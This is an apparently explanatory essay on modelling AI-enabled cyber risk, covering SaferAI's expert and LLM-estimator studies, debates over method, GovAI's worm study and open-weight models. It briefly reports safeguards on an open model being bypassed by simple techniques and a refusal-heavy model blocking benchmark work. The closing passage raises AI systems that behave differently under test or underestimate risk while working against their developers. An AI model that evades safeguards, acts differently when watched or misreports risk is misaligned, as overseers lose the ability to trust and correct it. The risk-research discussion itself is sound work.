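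Two sets of answers looked odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it. Another gave the same value for every task linked to a factor. This may be reasonable, because an expert who thinks a benchmark is uninformative about a factor has no reason to change their estimate as the tasks get harder.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether the experts' stated uncertainty made sense. They reasoned that experts whose best guesses are far from the group mean should give wider ranges to allow for being wrong. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group mean. A value of 1 would mean that the widest ranges always went with the most unusual guesses, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

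Murray and colleagues acknowledge that an expert with a high score may not be accurate. If one of the nine had investigated a new criminal tool that the others had never heard of, he would be right to give a narrow range far from the average, but doing so would lower his score. The other eight might agree closely because they had all read the same reports. To measure accuracy, SaferAI would need to ask questions with known answers. It could then check, for instance, whether the experts' 80% confidence ranges contained the truth 80% of the time.

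### Objections to relying on experts

Nine people who happened to be available may not represent their profession, and those who accept such an invitation may be unusually worried about AI or unusually interested in it. Murray and colleagues defend their even smaller pilot by pointing out that small panels are common in Delphi studies because leading specialists have little time. They cite a 2005 methodological paper which says researchers may use small expert samples with confidence. But the same paper notes that Delphi studies rarely have fewer than ten participants, and both of SaferAI's panels were smaller than that.

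Few people understand both cyberattacks and AI, which Murray and colleagues give as a reason for trying LLM estimators. One participant in the pilot raised his estimate to 60% for a task he found very impressive, "even if I personally don't understand exactly what's going on at every stage". Group discussion is meant to help, because someone who knows AI can explain a task to someone who knows networks, but it can't help much if nobody in the group has seen criminals use an AI that capable.

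SaferAI's baseline may also anchor the experts' estimates. In the pilot, the final estimates for the easiest task were all between 25.5% and 30%, close to the 25% baseline the experts had just read. Making that baseline accurate is a better safeguard than letting each expert choose one, because uplift is a change from the baseline, and with different baselines, disagreements about ordinary crime would mix with disagreements about AI.

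The hardest objection to answer is that the benchmark tasks sometimes have little to do with the step an expert is judging. The clearest case is social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or money. Several of the nine scenarios begin with phishing, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests persuasion. SaferAI replies that progress on the benchmarks gives some indication of general AI ability. That is plausible, but the expert still has to guess how well an AI that can exploit a software flaw would write a deceptive email. SaferAI accepts that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of its approach, and is working on adding other evidence, such as tests on simulated company networks and records of real incidents.

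Research on group judgement gives the method some support. The pilot cites Hanea and colleagues (2016), who found that the discussion stage of the IDEA protocol made answers more accurate. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, cite numerous studies in which a group's average or median estimate was more accurate than those of its individual members, because their errors tend to cancel out. But shared errors cancel less well, and each of the pilot's groups settled on a shared argument. Halstead and Righetti also mention a recent study suggesting that a small number of skilled traders produce most of the accuracy of prediction markets. If expert panels work the same way, SaferAI might gain more by choosing people with good forecasting records than by recruiting more cybersecurity specialists. So far it has used superforecasters only to run the discussion.

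### Should experts estimate the total directly?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who had reviewed the pilot paper, raised a more basic objection on the forum LessWrong. He doubted that it helps to ask experts about each attack step and multiply the answers. He suggested describing the AI to them in detail and asking how much damage it will cause in a year. He expected this to give a better estimate, especially when experts know more about the AI than its benchmark scores. His example was Claude Mythos Preview, an AI that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. He thought experts could learn little about its likely impact from its scores. He still wanted experts to explain their estimates, with explicit calculations where useful, so that others could check them.

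Jakub Kryś of SaferAI replied that workshop experts found narrow questions easier to reason about and reached agreement on them more easily. He cited the textbook *Uncertain Judgements*, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that breaking a question down improves estimates, but said the studies are old and may not apply to SaferAI's kind of model. He also said that a single figure for total damage would not show where the risk comes from, which defenders need to know to decide what to fix.

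Roger thought easier agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every factor but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine. Multiplying the agreed figures would hide that disagreement in a formula that SaferAI had chosen and that most of the experts might reject.

He listed several things that the multiplication leaves out, any of which could change the answer greatly:

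- If an attack becomes very profitable, far more criminals will attempt it.
- As losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, and the easiest victims will already have been hit.
- Governments or AI companies may intervene if damage is heading towards very high levels.
- AI may make entirely new kinds of attack possible.
- Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws in their own software, but publicising flaws faster than users can install the fixes might make things worse.

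An expert who estimates total damage can take all of this into account. In SaferAI's survey, an expert who expects insurers to force small firms to improve their security after the first wave of attacks can't include that belief in their answers, because the model holds defences fixed. Roger would rather use narrow estimates as one input to a broader judgement than derive the risk from them through what he called a "legible-but-rigid process".

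Kryś agreed that the fixed picture of attackers and defenders is probably the biggest drawback of the current models. SaferAI could let factors vary together, but experts would then have to estimate how strongly they are linked, and poor estimates might do more harm than good. He doubted that the direct question would avoid the problem. Experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, as happened in the pilot, and with a broad question each might imagine a different scenario without anyone noticing. When they disagree about a well-defined step, the analysts can be more confident that the disagreement is real. He conceded that averaging over many interpretations might be an advantage, as it is when forecasters pool their guesses, and that he had no good counterargument. SaferAI has not compared the two approaches because it lacks the time and the money to pay experts, but it would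 like to use direct estimates to check and correct the detailed ones.

Roger suspected that most of the difficulty lies in building the risk model. If so, better answers to narrow questions would not improve the final estimate much. He suggested that a small group of specialists making their best overall judgement, without a formal procedure, might do nearly as well.

Halstead and Righetti review research with mixed findings on whether breaking a question into parts makes estimates more accurate. Doing so has helped in some cases. But when data are sparse, simple models generally forecast as well as or better than complex ones, partly because each extra factor gives researchers another choice that outsiders find hard to scrutinise.

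### GovAI's study of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used both methods on one problem. They studied worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves) that destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that the two major examples from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. The main obstacle to building another is finding what they call an elite exploit, a way into widely used software that gives an attacker extensive control without the victim having to click on anything.

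The respondents received the result of an imaginary uplift study instead of a benchmark score. In the study, the best AI systems enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. This result is much closer to the harm than a competition task is, so experts have less to infer. The respondents also had to assume that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards.

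GovAI invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700 each. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts responded in the first wave, and 13 superforecasters and four experts responded in the second. Respondents estimated how capable and how willing each class of attacker would be, and the researchers combined these figures with their own estimate of the damage from a worm. In the first wave, respondents also estimated the overall risk directly.

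In the direct estimates, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled under the imaginary result, and median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. According to the risk model, the AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm alone. Both methods give effects in the billions of dollars, but they aren't a close check on each other because one covers every worm and the other only the first. No one can tell which is more accurate, because the question was hypothetical.

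The study provides some evidence for Kryś's side of the argument. The researchers, the experts and the superforecasters broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed substantially about which attackers it would come from. Estimates of the total alone would not have revealed this disagreement, which matters to a government deciding whether to prepare for lone hackers or hostile states. The result was the reverse of Roger's worry that experts would agree on the parts but disagree on the total.

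GovAI's survey shares some weaknesses with SaferAI's. It used a small convenience sample, some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report, and respondents had no chance to discuss their answers. Halstead and Righetti withheld their own estimates to avoid anchoring respondents, but they now think they should have shared them, because they could then have seen why people disagreed.

The respondents also predicted when AI would reach the imagined level of ability. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029. After Anthropic developed Mythos, Halstead and Righetti thought both dates looked too late. SaferAI's experts did not have to predict the pace of AI progress, because each question specified what the AI could do.

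## What the nine cyberattack models found, and how far the figures can be trusted

Human experts estimated AI uplift, meaning how much AI helps attackers, for only one of SaferAI's nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses (scenario 5). SaferAI relied on LLMs to estimate it for the other eight.

The analysts used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, and prompted it to answer as five cybersecurity experts with different skills. For each estimate, they gave it the baseline value and a description of the benchmark task. It had to break the task into steps, rate their difficulty, make a first estimate, work out what its range implied and then give a final answer. The analysts tried a second round, as in a human panel, but this made little difference to the quality of the estimates, so they used only one. A single cybersecurity expert then checked all the values for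 implausible ones.

### How the LLM estimators compare with people

Murray and colleagues also ran the LLM estimators on scenario 5 to compare their answers with those of the nine human experts. The LLMs' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of gangs, the LLM estimates were often lower, by up to 70%.

Such gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors. If the LLM estimators put the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack each 55% below the human figure, their estimate of total risk would be 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about one-eleventh, of the human estimate. The actual difference between the LLM and human estimates of total uplift was sometimes more than tenfold.

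Extreme values account for part of this. More than three-quarters of the simulated values in the human experts' distribution fall below its average, because a minority of very large values pull the average up. The LLM estimates varied less, perhaps because five personas of one model differ less than nine people do. Human experts also became less certain as the imagined AI became more capable, while the LLM estimators' uncertainty showed no clear trend.

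The LLM estimators sometimes made the same mistake as one expert in the pilot, giving a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. Murray and colleagues suggest that the LLM may have judged how relevant a task was to the attack step, or may have ranked the tasks' difficulty more accurately than SaferAI did. The nine human experts avoided this mistake, but they saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give rising estimates.

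Murray and colleagues think the LLM estimates of total risk may be systematically too low. Their view assumes that the human experts were more accurate, which nobody has tested.

Mario Fritz, a co-author of SaferAI's cyber paper, has since helped test LLM panels on questions with known answers. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) showed each panel the scores of several AI systems on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked it to predict another system's score. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by about five percentage points on average across three benchmarks. Guessing the average of the other scores would have missed by 12 to 20 points. But when they hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the predictions became little better than noise. Most of the accuracy came from knowing which AI systems were involved, but SaferAI's questions describe a hypothetical AI only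 by the hardest task it can do. The panels' ranges were also unreliable, containing the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated SaferAI's pilot and its nine-expert study with LLM panels. The panels agreed with the human experts on most quantities and diverged most on open-ended counts and distant extrapolations. The researchers traced one systematic gap in the ransomware study to a question that was unclear about what the estimators should assume, and the gap closed when they clarified it. Some of the difference that SaferAI attributed to cautious LLM estimators may therefore come from how the questions were worded.

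Language models have also become better forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a project that publishes weekly AI-made forecasts of catastrophic risks, the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters on the forecasting test ForecastBench. This is encouraging, but forecasts of events can eventually be checked against what happened. The chance that an attacker of a given ability succeeds is harder to check because, as Lorenz and Fritz point out, it is a rate under stated assumptions, and a single outcome is consistent with many different rates.

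### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected yearly damage was higher at the late-2025 setting than at baseline, and higher still at the saturated setting. The largest increase at the late-2025 setting was in scenario 1, in which amateurs use phishing to redirect payments. The LLM estimators' explanations included the point that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. Across the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attacker's skill and the uplift from AI.

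No single risk factor dominated across the scenarios. The same factor could account for most of the change in one scenario and contribute nothing, or even fall, in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. According to the LLM estimators' explanations, more attempts would increase the risk of arrest, and attackers lacked the infrastructure to make them.

The total number of attacks rose most in scenario 1 and in scenario 2, where small groups steal data and threaten to publish it. In scenario 2, AI at the late-2025 setting did not make an attack more likely to succeed, so the extra risk came from other factors. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows how AI can increase the number of attacks. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort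 17 organisations in one month, with demands of up to $500,000.

SaferAI also examined whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims, and found no clear sign of this for ransomware. In its models, AI increased the number of gangs and successful attacks against small businesses, but made little difference to the number of gangs attacking large companies. This comparison may be misleading, because human experts estimated the uplift for small businesses and LLM estimators did so for large companies. On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the humans' uplift estimates were much higher, so the difference between small and large victims could simply be due to who made the estimates.

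The two power-grid scenarios don't have this problem because LLM estimators supplied the estimates for both. In these scenarios, the number of attackers grew more for large utilities than for small ones, especially at saturation, but successful attacks grew less.

### Why risk fell in two scenarios

At the late-2025 setting, estimated risk fell below baseline for ransomware attacks on large companies (scenario 6) and for espionage by a leading state (scenario 9). Murray and colleagues give two reasons.

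According to the LLM estimators' explanations, AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, though a leading state's hackers could probably limit the trouble. But even small reductions matter because the model multiplies its four risk factors. If all four fall by 10%, total risk falls by 34%. All four did fall in the espionage scenario. In the ransomware scenario, AI raised the probability of success, but the estimators lowered the expected ransom.

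The other reason is that the LLM estimators often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even when they predict no change from AI. For example, the baseline number of gangs ranged from 1 to 40, with 10 most likely and a mean of 13.5. If an LLM estimator predicts no change and repeats the best guess of 10, but gives a range of 5 to 15, the mean drops to 10. The model would then show AI reducing the number of gangs by 26%.

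Murray and colleagues don't say how much of the fall comes from each cause. The narrowing also reduced some factors in scenarios where total risk rose, including those for data theft, the sale of stolen access and attacks that flood a service with traffic, so the uplift estimated for these scenarios may be too low. The effect is strongest where the baseline range is most lopsided, so it can change which scenarios appear to get the most uplift. SaferAI could avoid much of this by asking estimators how many times larger or smaller a factor would become and applying the answer to the whole baseline distribution.

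Some real-world evidence also counts against the modelled fall in espionage. Jackson and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a campaign against government agencies and technology companies. One campaign can't show that the hackers did better than they would have without AI. But a capable group evidently thought AI was worth using, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which AI reduces the number of attacks.

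### Shifting bottlenecks

SaferAI used the human experts' estimates for scenario 5 to find the steps at which attackers most often fail. It calculated each step's share of the attack's difficulty by dividing the logarithm of that step's probability of success by the sum of the logarithms for all the steps. With the most likely baseline values, running malicious code accounts for 25% of the difficulty, getting into the network for 19%, spreading to other machines for 16% and gaining administrator rights for 13%.

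SaferAI reports that without AI, gaining administrator rights is a bigger obstacle than spreading to other machines, and that AI at the late-2025 setting reverses the order. But the most likely values make spreading the bigger obstacle even without AI. The reported order probably differs because the range for administrator rights extends down to 25%, which pulls its average well below the best guess of 70%. A defender who moved money from one step to the other because of this finding would be relying on the analysts' uncertainty about the baseline.

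At saturation, getting into the network becomes less of an obstacle relative to both of these steps. This result is more useful to defenders because it suggests they should prepare to stop intruders who are already inside. But it depends on what the experts imagined an AI with a perfect benchmark score could do.

Experts' estimates also rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. BountyBench uses flaws in real software, so experts may learn more about real attacks from its tasks. But the five BountyBench tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty, and Murray and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

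### What it would take to validate the models

SaferAI has not compared its models with data on real attacks, although it calls this an essential step. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They think the results can support relative judgements, such as which defences to improve first. However, the narrowed ranges and the mix of human and LLM estimates also make comparisons between scenarios unreliable.

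To test a model properly, analysts would predict the number of attackers, successful attacks and losses over some period, given the AI that criminals had, and compare the prediction with records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, explains why this is difficult even for cybercrime. Estimates of damage vary widely between sources. The usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI played a part. As criminals come to use AI routinely, attacks carried out without it will also become harder to find, and analysts will lose the baseline from which they measure uplift.

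The pace of AI progress also makes the predictions hard to test. By the time a year of incident data is available, criminals will be using better AI than they had when the year began, and defenders will have changed their systems. If losses differ from the prediction, the error could lie in the baseline, the uplift estimates, the assumption of fixed defences or the assumed level of AI.

Researchers can test parts of a model more easily than the whole. If experts had predicted that AI would raise novice hackers' success at one attack step from 50% to 70% and an uplift study found 55%, analysts could correct that step without waiting for a year of crime statistics. Such a study is practical with amateurs, but not with a top state hacking unit. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones change the result most, although a result that barely changes can still be wrong.

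SaferAI has published the code for its LLM estimators and has said it will release all nine models in full. Outside researchers could then check whether the main findings hold under different assumptions about ranges.

### AI has outgrown the late-2025 setting

The late-2025 setting corresponds to the best results available when SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 55% of Cybench, and an OpenAI coding agent running o3 had completed 12.5% of BountyBench. For the scenario in which hackers attack a large electricity utility, the LLM estimators consistently wrote in their explanations that AI at this level could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits.

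That changed within months. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, as the first AI able to build such exploits by itself from start to finish. By September, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from Zhipu AI with similar abilities, was available with few restrictions. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Their main point is that attackers can now get AI well beyond SaferAI's late-2025 setting. The researchers' employer competes with Zhipu, but that point doesn't depend on the comparison with Anthropic's models.

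SaferAI's method can account for this kind of progress only until an AI completes every task. After that, a better AI gets the same score and therefore the same estimated risk, even if it can break into networks that its predecessor could not. Human experts were also least certain about the saturated setting, where an AI completes every task.

Besides network tests and incident records, SaferAI plans to use transcripts showing how AI systems behave. These indicators would be closer to real attacks, but experts would have to answer more questions. If every risk factor depended on two benchmarks with five levels each, each factor would have 25 combinations, and each expert in the ransomware study would have faced 250 questions a round instead of 50. Murray and colleagues suggest asking only about combinations likely to raise the risk, or adding an intermediate variable for general ability.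 Otherwise SaferAI would have to rely even more on LLM estimators.

### Open models and the question of access

The risk models' assumption of unrestricted access is nearly true for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro have cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. So even perfect safeguards on closed models would delay attackers' access to similar abilities by only a few months.

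In August 2026, SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. The reported results cover capability and refusals, not expected damage. SaferAI would need this kind of evidence to give its risk models a factor for access.

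### Berkeley's alternative for setting thresholds

In their threshold paper, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed a different way to use Bayesian networks. SaferAI starts with a particular attack and estimates its yearly damage. The Berkeley researchers start with a decision, such as whether to pause the release of an AI system, and want a network that gives the probability that the risk has crossed an agreed limit. They don't propose a specific limit. Their case study on phishing covers how AI makes messages more realistic, personalises them and automates the attackers' infrastructure, and how defenders use AI to detect phishing.

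The Berkeley approach includes defences in the network, but SaferAI's current models hold them fixed. The Berkeley approach is also meant to update as new evidence arrives. Murray and colleagues concede that their own network can only be used to calculate the overall probability of success, and not, for example, how success at one step changes the odds at another.

This flexibility can require many estimates. If five yes-or-no conditions affect an outcome, experts may have to estimate 32 probabilities, one for each combination. With ten conditions, the number is 1,024. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

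Developers of both methods wrote the workshop paper together and treat the two as complementary. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model for choosing defences must describe in detail how attacks unfold, while a model for enforcing a limit must show clearly whether the limit has been crossed. They also recommend keeping several models with different assumptions. Two models' estimates of total damage might differ by a factor of ten, but if both showed that better email security would prevent more harm than better backups, that would be enough to act on.

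Their discussion of coverage is less favourable to SaferAI's hope that regulators will set limits on yearly harm. Any set of scenarios leaves out some attacks, so the estimated total is more like a lower bound. An estimate above the limit can show that an AI system is too dangerous, but one below it can't show that the system is safe enough, which a developer seeking to release it would have to demonstrate.

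### Beyond cybercrime

SaferAI has begun applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attacks with these weapons are so rare that analysts have few records to build a baseline from. Analysts also have no equivalent of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue for these attacks.

Other researchers have estimated biological risk by asking about the outcome directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the increase amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year. The study provides the kind of total that SaferAI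 wants, without a chain of separately estimated steps. But it would be almost impossible to confirm from experience that the yearly probability had risen from 0.3% to 1.5%.

Manipulation also lacks a standard list of steps, and analysts would first have to decide what counts as a successful attack, which might be a changed opinion or a changed vote.

SaferAI originally planned to use the quantitative method for loss of control, but Jakub Kryś has since said that it is pursuing a very different and more qualitative approach. There are no past cases from which to estimate frequencies, and an AI that recognises a test may behave differently during it. LLM estimators would be especially hard to trust for this risk. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when language models assess the risks of systems like themselves, and an AI that was already working against its developers would have a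 reason to underestimate the risk.
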